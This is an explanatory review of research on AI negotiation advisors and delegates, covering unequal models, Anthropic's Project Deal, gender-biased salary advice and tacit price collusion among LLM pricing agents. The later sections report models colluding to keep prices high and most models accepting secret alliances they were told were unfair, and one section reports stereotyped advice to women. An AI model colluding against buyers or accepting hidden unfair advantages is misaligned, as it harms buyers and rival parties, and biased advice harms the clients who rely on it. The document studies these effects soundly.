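Two copies of the same model were no better at reaching agreement than two different models. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal, and the pairs obtained 95% to 99% of the surplus. Results were weakest when Qwen3-Max was the seller. Pairing GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini also did not significantly change the surplus. Two clients who use different products therefore needn't expect a worse joint result, although the choice of model did affect how the two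 sides divided the surplus.

### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues found no benefit from advisors, while Rana and colleagues found a very large one. The kind of help can't explain the difference, since people made the decisions in both experiments, but the time they had may explain part of it. In an hour, a person can ask for reasons, correct the AI's assumptions and arrive with a plan, whereas less than a minute leaves time only to accept or reject a recommendation. NegoMate's success in the MIT competition also came from preparation, which MIT Sloan says AI agents can repeat "with unusual consistency".

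The benefit of AI help also depends on how much surplus there is to find. If the van's seller and buyer discuss only the price, AI help can increase their joint gain only by preventing an impasse. If they also discuss the delivery date, it can help them find terms that increase their joint gain. The chip game had many profitable trades, but players could exchange only two colors at a time and couldn't talk freely about what they wanted. The supply contract had only one quantity to get right, and the delegates knew every figure except the buyer's demand. The scores of 95% for the supply contract and 62% for the chip game therefore don't mean that the supply-chain delegates were better negotiators.

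Liang and Xu also had no human group, so their results can't show that delegates do better than people. They cite earlier experiments in which people bargaining with private information also agreed most of the time and with little delay. Qian and colleagues compared delegates with people directly in the chip game and found that groups of GPT-4o delegates averaged 0.54 with four colors, the same as people. Unlike people, the delegates reached that average by making generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted.

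The near-universal agreement in the supply-chain experiment probably reflects the experiment's rules more than the models' skill. Both sides got nothing without a deal, so any profitable contract was better than none, and all the delegates had similar instructions. GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in at least 90% of its supply-chain negotiations, but about a third of the final-round negotiations failed in the MIT competition, where some participants gave it ruthless instructions. How often the same model reaches agreement can therefore depend on its instructions and on what its client would lose without a deal.

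Newer models seem to find more of the surplus, at least when they act as delegates. *PieArena* (2026) compared AI agents with people in 167 negotiations at a business school and found that the best agents performed at the level of MBA students. Adding software and instructions to structure the agents' reasoning helped weaker models much more than leading ones. More elaborate instructions also helped in the chip game. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than people when Qian and colleagues tested it with simple instructions, but it reached 0.595 with the more elaborate ones that Zhu and colleagues wrote.

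Negotiators often miss trades that would benefit both sides. A better model won't fully solve this if it advises only one side. In the van example, neither advisor knows what the delivery date is worth to the other client. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports an experiment with 344 people in which an AI interviewed both sides in confidence and then proposed revised deals. Of the pairs offered a revised deal, 87% accepted it.

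## Who gains when the two advisors are unequal

A deal can capture the whole surplus and still give nearly all of it to one side. Whether that is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and people who worry about unequal AI help may be using any of four definitions.

*Equal access* means that both clients can get AI help of similar quality. A *fair procedure* lets both sides negotiate under the same rules, without deception, and walk away if they want to. A *fair division* gives each side a justifiable share of the surplus, such as half. The *feeling of fairness* is the clients' belief that the outcome is fair. In the van sale, any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

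| What happens | Price | Equal access | Fair procedure | Even division | Both feel it was fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the same chatbot, but the buyer instructs his far better | $8,500 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only the buyer has AI, and he offers to split the difference | $9,500 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both use the same chatbot, and the buyer lies about a deadline | $9,500 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
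| Both use the same chatbot, but the seller's had told her to expect $11,000 | $9,500 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first case, the seller gets $500 more than the dealer offered and never learns that the buyer would have paid $11,000, so she has no reason to feel cheated. Standards other than an even split are also defensible. If similar vans sell for $9,000, many people would call that price fair, although it gives the buyer two-thirds of the surplus.

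### Project Deal

In April 2026, Anthropic published the full results of Project Deal, in which Claude delegates traded 69 employees' belongings over a week in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

The company ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, belongings and instructions. In two runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees didn't know the models differed. One of the all-Opus runs was the real market, and employees exchanged the goods from its 186 deals.

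Because chance decided who got which model in the mixed runs, Anthropic could estimate what the better model was worth to a client.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
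| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

In one case, the same two employees traded the same broken folding bike in different runs. It sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Opus's advantage was about 13% of the average price of $20.05 for sellers and 12% for buyers. The sellers' advantage of $2.68 is 22% of the median price of $12, but an average effect is better compared with the average price. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades. A client would still benefit from that, but it isn't the same as bargaining harder over a given item.

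Employees rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. On this scale, 1 meant unfair to one party, 7 meant unfair to the other, and 4 was the midpoint. The average can be near 4 even if some deals were rated unfair, because a 2 and a 6 average to 4.

The employees also ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold in the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker models may not notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference.

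Even aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for about $26 more to begin with. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The models were assigned at random, but employees chose the style of their own instructions.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and they traded small items with money the company had given them. One wanted his colleagues to think he was nice. Strangers bargaining over a house would have more reason to press an advantage and to check whether they had got a good price.

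### Unequal models in other experiments

An earlier experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found a similar disadvantage. Nine models bargained as delegates over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To measure the disadvantage of using a weaker model, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 bargain against itself as a baseline, then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models.

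Buyers with a weak model paid 1.1% to 2.1% more than the baseline, while sellers with a weak model received 6.9% to 14.1% less. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage than their prices, because their costs didn't change. If a seller pays $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100, the price is 14% lower but the profit is 70% lower. The comparison used only 39 cases that every pairing had settled. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the dollar figures mostly reflect homes.

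Weak models also made costlier mistakes. A small Qwen model exceeded its client's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so it would hurt clients with little money most. But buyers' delegates bargained less when they had more to spend, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the retail price.

Newer models still differ, but less predictably. In the supply-contract experiment by Liang and Xu, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 negotiated in every combination. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

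| | Seller has GPT-5.2 | Seller has GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer has GPT-5.2** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **Buyer has GPT-5-mini** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Each side did better with the stronger model, but how much better depended on the role and the opponent. A buyer facing a GPT-5.2 seller gained only 2.7 percentage points by upgrading, while a seller facing a GPT-5.2 buyer gained 14.4.

When models came from different companies, general ability was a poor predictor of how much of the surplus each one kept. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% on average when it sold to flagship models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

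Buyers and sellers who used the same model didn't split the surplus evenly either. The buyer got 38% when both sides used GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. At those shares, the van would sell for about $9,860 with GPT-5.2 on both sides and about $8,260 with Qwen3-Max. Two clients with equal access can therefore get very unequal deals, depending on which of them is selling.

The delegates' beliefs about delay affected the outcome more than the choice of model did. Buyers got about 67% of the surplus when their instructions made them much more patient than the seller, and about 26% when the seller was the more patient one. A client can write such instructions for free, but in this experiment each delegate also knew how patient the other was, whereas a real counterpart would have to rely on the client's claim.

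*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business and bargain with its suppliers. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596, so recent models still differ widely. But *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, except within Google's Gemini series. A client who pays for the larger version of a model will probably get better bargaining, but the most expensive product on the market may not be the best negotiator.

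### The cost of the label "AI"

A client can also lose because the other side knows about the AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) separated this effect from the AI's skill by using no AI. The researchers put 2,234 people into groups of three and labeled each player to the others as either human or AI, without telling players their own label.

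Each group of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division and leave out the third. In groups with both labels, players with the AI label earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players with the human label.

The gap started with the opening offers. When players with the human label faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players with the AI label showed the same preference. Worse terms for "AI" players within agreements accounted for about 71% of the gap. Exclusion from agreements played a smaller part, since "AI" players were in 83.5% of final agreements and "human" players in 88.2%.

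Some groups read that the AI was acting for a human, as a delegate does. The gap barely changed, at £0.148 per round instead of £0.160. People who use an AI delegate may therefore end up with less money because of others' attitudes toward AI, even if the delegate negotiates as well as they would.

The experiment didn't test people who openly use an advisor. Someone who does still makes the offers themselves, so the penalty could be smaller. It could also take a different form, for example if the counterpart assumes every friendly sentence came from a chatbot.

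### Different salary advice for women and men

Even one advisor can treat its clients unequally. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent AI models 86,000 requests for advice about job negotiations. Unlike most experiments in this field, theirs tested the advice models give.

In the main test, equally qualified candidates for the same jobs differed only in their first names and pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models also gave men a wider negotiating range.

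The models then ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They gave higher priority to remote work, parental leave and flexible hours for women, and to stock options, relocation assistance and severance pay for men. In an earlier test with open-ended questions, women received 80% of the recommendations to ask for childcare support. The requests contained no information about children or family plans.

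Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults which terms they associated with a breadwinner and which with a caregiver. The answers closely matched the models' priorities. The correlation was −0.71, where a negative value means the models favored caregiver terms for women and breadwinner terms for men.

This bias differs from sycophancy because the women hadn't expressed any preference for the models to agree with. It would be hard for a client to notice. If an advisor tells a woman to put remote work first, the advice looks sensible, and she never sees what a man with the same résumé would be told. If she follows her advisor's suggestion, stock options may never come up in the talks.

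The study measured advice rather than salaries, and many of the differences were modest. The requests contained little personal information, so a client who states her priorities might get less stereotyped advice. She can leave out her name and gender, or ask again in a new chat as a man and compare the answers. Neither method is reliable if the product has stored her identity from earlier conversations.

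### The argument that cheap AI levels the field

So far, the evidence suggests that unequal help produces unequal deals. Some economists and policy researchers nevertheless expect AI to reduce inequality between individuals and organizations. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. Individuals get worse deals than organizations largely because they lack expertise and practice.
2. AI can supply both.
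3. Good AI help will be cheap enough for almost everyone.
4. Individuals will be able to use it well.
5. Organizations won't take back the gains.

The first premise is often true. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give the example in *The Coasean Singularity?* of people who buy a home about once a decade and face professionals who do it every day. But some parties are weak because they have no one else to deal with. *MERIT* found that buyers' delegates did worse against a monopoly seller whichever model they used. If the van's seller had no offer from a dealer and needed the money by Friday, an advisor could help her look for another buyer, but it couldn't change her deadline.

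Shahidi and colleagues support the second premise by noting that AI can draw on the experience of millions of transactions, which would give every user the bargaining power of someone who transacts often. This is reasonable for standard tactics and market prices, but less convincing where an organization has private data, such as a landlord's records of what past tenants agreed to pay. But better information doesn't always help, since the sellers' delegates that Cosentino and colleagues tested gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities.

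Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies tomorrow, and that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Software is cheap to copy, but Shahidi and colleagues note that if an AI performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. They expect the advantage of buying more computing power to shrink as returns diminish.

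*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes advantages other than the model itself, including access to proprietary databases and the ability to run many AI agents at once. Organizations can also spread fixed costs. If a company spends $50,000 testing instructions and uses them in 10,000 contracts, the testing costs $5 per contract. A woman selling one van can't justify spending anything like $50,000 on testing, even if her model is just as good.

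The fourth premise is that having an AI is different from benefiting from it. Sharp and colleagues stress that formal access doesn't guarantee effective use. In support of this, people who sold the same Camry with the same AI model differed in machine fluency. In Rana's study of executives, the two sides' gains were nearly equal when both had AI, but those executives had also taken the same course.

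In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested the fifth premise in a simulated car rental market. Six AI sellers posted prices to 200 AI renters, half of whom had an assistant. The contract included an extra that the seller had preselected and the renter could cancel online. Renters without an assistant canceled it in time in 36% of rentals. The rate was 93% with an assistant that only gave advice and 97% with one that could cancel the extra for them.

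Assistants of the second kind saved their clients $13.70 a day when the sellers couldn't change their terms. When the sellers could respond, they cut the fees and raised the daily rate, and the saving fell to $8.70. Renters without an assistant paid only $0.40 more in the main simulation, a difference that could be due to chance, although a simpler simulation had predicted that they would pay $3.60 more.

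So sellers took back about a third of the gain. The exact share may not apply to real markets, because the simulated renters read the fine print on 82.5% of days, while real shoppers almost never do. The simulated renters also followed advice far more faithfully than the people in the chip-trading game. Sellers in the simulation could protect their income more simply by accepting cancellations only by phone. Assisted renters then canceled in time in no more than 13% of rentals.

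Together, the premises support a weaker claim, that AI can narrow the gap between individuals and organizations where the gap comes from a lack of knowledge. This can be true even when one side has better AI help. Suppose a dealer usually gets 80% of the surplus when he bargains with a private seller and neither has AI. If both get advisors and his is better, he might get 65%. The seller would still be at a disadvantage, but her share would have risen from 20% to 35%. If his share rose to 85% instead, AI would have widened the gap.

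Project Deal and the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues can't distinguish these outcomes because neither included a market in which people bargained for themselves. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats it as an open question whether inequality between AI agents is worse than the inequality that already exists. To answer it, researchers would need to compare the same unequal pairs of clients with and without AI.

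### Proposed remedies

**Disclosing the model.** A rule could require an AI company to tell clients which model represents them, or require clients to tell their counterparts. Under the first rule, Project Deal's employees would have known that some of them had the weaker model. But a client can't learn much from a model's name, as Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller show. A better disclosure would give the prices the model typically gets for buyers and for sellers in comparable deals.

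Telling the counterpart is riskier for the client. The counterpart might make lower offers, as players did in the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, and could practice attacks on the same model in private. But a person who learns that she is bargaining against a strong delegate can get help of her own. Disclosure doesn't reveal the delegate's instructions or data, which may matter as much as the model.

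**Matching agents of similar ability.** *The Agentic Web* mentions proposals for credentials that would let an AI agent deal only with others of similar ability. This could work in a closed marketplace, where the operator can give everyone the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its runs. It is less useful to a tenant who can't choose what her landlord uses. Two sides with the same model can also give it different instructions, and some pairs of identical models produce results that strongly favor one role.

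**A guaranteed minimum.** Krier suggests that governments or charities could fund basic AI help for people who can't afford it, much as governments fund public defenders, or give them vouchers to spend on it. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, *universal basic agency*, which holds that justice requires adequate AI help for every citizen. They warn that relying on a single government provider could weaken competition and make it hard for people to switch.

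How good the minimum advisor must be depends on what it is used for. Suppose the shares from Liang and Xu's experiment applied to the van, and one side had GPT-5-mini while the other had GPT-5.2. Not having GPT-5.2 would cost the weaker side about $80 if it were the buyer and about $430 if it were the seller. Basic help might therefore be nearly enough for one side of a transaction but clearly inadequate for the other.

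**Rules for organizations.** Some disadvantages come from the terms an organization sets, and a better advisor can't remove them. For example, a seller can block an AI assistant by requiring customers to cancel by phone. A rule that customers must be able to cancel online would prevent this. It would also help people who have no AI, which disclosure and matching would not.

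## Collusion when rivals in procurement and pricing use similar models

AI can also advise rivals on the same side of a deal, such as two suppliers bidding for one contract. If both advisors recommend a high bid, both suppliers may profit at the buyer's expense.

### Four kinds of cooperation

People use the word "collusion" for several arrangements that differ in who loses and in whether they are legal.

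| Arrangement | Example | Who loses | Position under American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain between buyer and seller | The van's seller and buyer settle on $9,500 | Nobody | An ordinary contract |
| Tacit collusion between rivals | Two suppliers keep their bids high because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut | The buyer | Usually lawful |
| Agreed cartel | Two suppliers meet and fix their bids | The buyer | A crime |
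| Deal between two advisors | Both AIs in the van sale push for a quick agreement that suits neither client | The clients | A matter of loyalty to the client |

Tacit collusion and a cartel can produce the same price. They differ in whether the rivals agreed on it, which is hard to establish when each rival followed the advice of a similar model.

### A repeated tender

Suppose a city holds a tender for snow clearing every year. Two suppliers can each do the job for $80,000. The lower bid wins, and if the bids are equal, the city splits the work evenly. Both suppliers ask an AI advisor what to bid, and both advisors recommend $100,000. Each supplier then does half the work and makes a $10,000 profit, while the city pays $20,000 more than the job costs.

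Either supplier could bid $99,999, win the whole contract and make almost $20,000, a one-time gain of about $10,000. But its rival would notice and could bid lower the following year. If the two then compete until the price falls to $80,000, neither makes a profit in later years.

Undercutting therefore pays only if a supplier cares little about the future. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit from the next tender. A dollar from the tender after that is worth δ², and so on. If both suppliers keep bidding $100,000, each expects profits worth

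10,000(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 10,000/(1 − δ).

Undercutting brings in about $20,000 now and nothing afterward. High bids can last if

10,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 20,000, or δ ≥ 1/2.

The weight δ depends on a supplier's patience and the chance that the same suppliers will meet again. If a dollar next year is worth 91 cents today, and there is a 60% chance of another tender with the same two bidders, δ is about 0.55 (0.91 × 0.60), just enough to sustain collusion.

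The size of the markup doesn't change this threshold, because a smaller markup reduces the gain from undercutting and the later loss in the same proportion. But the threshold rises with the number of suppliers. With n equal suppliers, each gets 1/n of the profit by bidding high, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three suppliers and four-fifths for five.

Secrecy also raises the threshold for δ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for rivals who don't always detect a price cut. Applied to the two snow-clearing suppliers, it requires δ to be at least 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that a supplier notices the other's lower bid. If ρ is one-half, δ must be at least two-thirds. When the city splits the work after a tie, a supplier that gets no work knows at once that its rival bid less. If the city broke ties by tossing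 a coin and kept the winning price secret, the loser couldn't tell whether its rival had bid less or won the toss.

High bids can last when the condition holds, but they may not occur. Two patient suppliers who expect each other to compete may bid $80,000 every year. To start colluding without talking, they need some way to arrive at the same high price, and similar advice could provide one.

### Matching bids without collusion

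The suppliers might also both bid $100,000 because their models by default recommend adding 25% to cost. Two copies of one model often give the same default answer, so the suppliers' bids could match without any threat of retaliation, even in a tender that the city will never repeat.

Changing what the supplier tells the advisor can help distinguish the two explanations. If the supplier says this is the last tender, an advisor with a collusive strategy should recommend undercutting, while one with a fixed markup would still recommend $100,000. If the supplier says its rival cut its price last year, only the advisor with the collusive strategy should recommend retaliating.

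*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) tested whether AI bidders punished a rival's deviation and whether high prices depended on the bidders looking ahead. In two cases, the results were consistent with tacit collusion, although prices fell only partway when the bidders stopped looking ahead. In a third case, prices were also high but there was no sign of punishment, so the likelier cause was market power created by the electricity network. The study concludes that price levels alone aren't enough to distinguish collusion from market power.

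The city overpays in either case, but a shared default is easier to break. A supplier can win the whole contract year after year by undercutting a rival whose markup is fixed, because the rival won't lower its price in response.

### The first pricing experiments

Research on collusion between language models began with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In the paper's experiment, two firms sold similar products, and each used GPT-4 to set its price in each of 300 rounds. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits, but the models couldn't exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, retaliation, or that the rival was an AI.

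The competitive price in this market was 1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. One repeated that the delegate should protect profitability, and the other pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the two firms used different instructions, prices stayed above the competitive level. The firm whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more.

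Concern about price wars was part of the reason prices were high. The researchers returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced a delegate's notes to itself with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The delegate then set a substantially higher price than it had originally. The delegates also tended to lower their prices after a rival did and raise them after a rival did, much as the suppliers in the tender would have to do to keep bids high.

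The effect persists in newer models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profit-focused instructions, the average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive price.

The result depends on the model, however. Garra (2026) reran the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the profit-focused instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the instructions that mentioned undercutting, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

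These experiments are a better guide to a shop that changes its prices every day than to an annual tender, where 300 rounds would take 300 years. They also test models that set prices themselves, whereas a supplier with an AI advisor can ignore its recommendation and undercut a rival.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues used the same kind of market to test which differences between sellers weaken collusion. Their delegates ran on a mid-sized version of DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" delegates were told to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's, and "myopic" ones were told to ignore the future.

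Two patient delegates settled on an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive level. Two myopic delegates settled on the competitive price, consistent with the tender calculation. When one delegate was patient and the other myopic, the price was 10% above the competitive level. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the price was 7% above.

Fish and colleagues had found that instructions to prefer earlier profits barely changed prices. The two results are compatible because later rounds still mattered for the delegates in that study, but not for the myopic ones.

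Keppo and colleagues also report that four patient delegates raised prices by only 11%, half as much as two did. This understates the increase because the study compares all prices with the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price is lower with more sellers, and the study's demand formula puts it at about 1.37 for three, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The last two columns below use the competitive and monopoly prices for the actual number of sellers.

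| Patient sellers | Average price | Increase as reported | Increase over the right competitive price | Distance from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% |

Measured this way, buyers facing four sellers overpaid by about the same percentage as buyers facing two, and three sellers charged the full monopoly price. Adding a fourth and then a fifth seller still lowered the price. Prices also took longer to settle with more sellers, about 195 rounds with two and 542 with four. With five, they hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds, and the table gives the lowest price at that point.

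Collusion probably weakened because the larger groups had more trouble settling on a common price. Impatience can't explain it, since under the formula for the tender, a weight of 0.95 on future profits would sustain high bids among up to 20 suppliers.

### Same-model and mixed markets

If using similar models helps rivals collude, prices should be lower when every seller uses a different model. The evidence for this is mixed.

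Keppo and colleagues paired a model of about 32 billion parameters with one of about 14 billion. The price was 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two copies of the larger model, but it took more than twice as long to settle. Both models came from the same family, so the experiment varied model size but not vendor.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four sellers compete for 200 rounds using small, cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured collusion by profit, with 0% as the competitive level and 100% as the monopoly level.

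When all four sellers used the same model, the result depended heavily on which model it was. Claude markets averaged 79%, Gemini markets 72%, DeepSeek markets 24% and GPT markets −15%. The GPT figure was low because GPT's prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost customers, not because buyers paid less.

The table compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets for the models in it.

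| Sellers | Mixed market | Average of same-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 32% |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| One of each | 2% | 40% |

Across all runs, mixed markets averaged 31% and same-model markets 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mixing Gemini with Claude or DeepSeek seemed to increase collusion, while mixing Claude with DeepSeek or GPT seemed to reduce it. The market with one of each model had the clearest reduction, and its average price of 1.41 was close to the competitive price of 1.33. But Lee made seven such comparisons, and none remained significant under the study's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons, though the reduction in the four-model market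 remained significant under a second test.

An experiment with two sellers supports the same conclusion. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The sellers chose how much to produce rather than what price to charge.

These results conflict less than they seem. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakened when the sellers had different goals or information, but not when their models differed only in size. In Lee's experiment, the sellers had the same goal and information, and differences between models had no consistent effect. A supplier's instructions and its access to rivals' prices may therefore matter more than whether it and its rival use models from the same company.

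Lee's data also suggest that some of the high prices came from defaults. Every Gemini delegate opened at 3.00 and every Claude delegate at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05, before any of them had seen a rival's price. They cut their prices over the first 30 rounds or so and then mostly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini delegates lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude delegates only 18%. A strategy that depends on the threat of retaliation should respond to undercutting much more often. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit.

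A seller can profit by undercutting rivals whose models keep prices high. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini delegates did most to keep the market price high, but the DeepSeek delegates charged about six cents less and earned considerably more. This could mislead a regulator who assumes that the seller with the highest profit led the price increase.

In markets where prices settled, the sellers usually charged the same price to the cent, but that price wasn't always high. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price.

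Most evidence from real markets involves older pricing software. Lee cites Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, which found that in places with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This suggests that both rivals need to use software for margins to rise, but not that they need to use the same product.

### Instructions not to collude

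A client who doesn't want its AI to collude could simply tell it not to, but experiments disagree about whether this works.

Garra found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that priced at random worked best. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* found that a prohibition in the instructions didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

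Keppo and colleagues got a much stronger effect from a simple instruction. Two patient GPT-5-mini delegates charged an average of 2.31 without the instruction and 1.04 with it, barely above their cost of 1.00. The three studies used different models and wording, and the last two used different kinds of markets. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree.

An instruction that drives the price down to cost also eliminates the supplier's profit. The competitive price was 1.47, so a supplier could have charged more than cost without colluding. A supplier that sees its profit disappear would probably remove the instruction, and the buyer would have no way to know.

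### Auctions and winner-takes-all markets

Undercutting is more tempting in a tender than in most of these experiments, because a supplier who bids slightly more than a rival loses the whole contract rather than only some customers.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning algorithms end up pricing near cost in such a market, though some need millions of rounds. Language model delegates could keep prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round. They moved toward the competitive price when they instead saw summaries of their own past profits and updated their pricing plan only every 25 rounds.

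When the researchers paired different setups, one delegate sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices could stay above cost. A buyer can therefore overpay even when two suppliers submit different bids.

This experiment is the closest to the snow-clearing tender, and it suggests that a city should be careful about publishing every past bid. But the two setups also differed in how often the delegates acted and in whether they chose one price or a range of prices, so the result doesn't show how much hiding rivals' bids would achieve by itself.

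Fish and colleagues also tested an auction in which two bidders competed for an item that was worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its bid, so competition should have pushed bids up to the item's value. Bidders whose instructions pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below that value and earned an average of 11.5% of it, compared with 0.6% for bidders whose instructions pointed out that higher bids win more auctions. In a tender the lowest bid wins, so suppliers face a similar temptation to bid high. Telling an AI to "protect our margin" is closer to the instructions that emphasized profit.

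Sharing a model may slightly correlate rivals' bids even without any strategy. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a slight correlation (0.053) between the bids of two deployments of the same model after accounting for public information, and almost none between those of different models.

None of these experiments reproduced a real tender, which has detailed specifications, quality scores and suppliers with different costs. Those features would make a common price harder for rivals to find and for a buyer to recognize.

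### Offers of a secret advantage

The delegates in the pricing experiments couldn't talk to each other. If they could, tacit collusion might turn into an agreed cartel. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied a market in which AI sellers could chat. According to Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), monitoring the sellers and restricting their messages reduced coordination.

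In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether models would accept a way to collude if offered one. In two games, one about bluffing and one about a shared resource, a player could form a secret alliance with another and get either a private channel or a strategic hint. Players were told that the advantage was unfair to the others, and they could refuse it without penalty.

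Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two refused, but often accepted the same advantage when the offer omitted "unfair" and similar words. When the offer included ethical concerns instead, most of the larger models nearly always refused. In the games themselves, which the researchers ran with smaller models, the allies gained at the other players' expense.

These results come from games, where a model might treat a secret alliance as part of the game, so they may not apply to markets. They are still a reason for a procurement platform to block private messages between suppliers' delegates instead of relying on the models to refuse, because someone who wants a rival's delegate to join a scheme is unlikely to describe it as unfair.

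### Competition law and shared tools

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A supplier that independently bids high because it expects its rival to do the same hasn't made an agreement. Courts can infer an agreement from matching conduct only with further evidence, such as secret meetings or bids that would make no sense for a supplier acting alone.

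Rivals can also agree through a common partner, in what lawyers call a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. The partner is the hub, and its dealings with each rival are the spokes. To prove a conspiracy among the rivals, a plaintiff must also show the rim, an understanding among the rivals themselves.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and proposed restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the proposal and that the plan required their cooperation.

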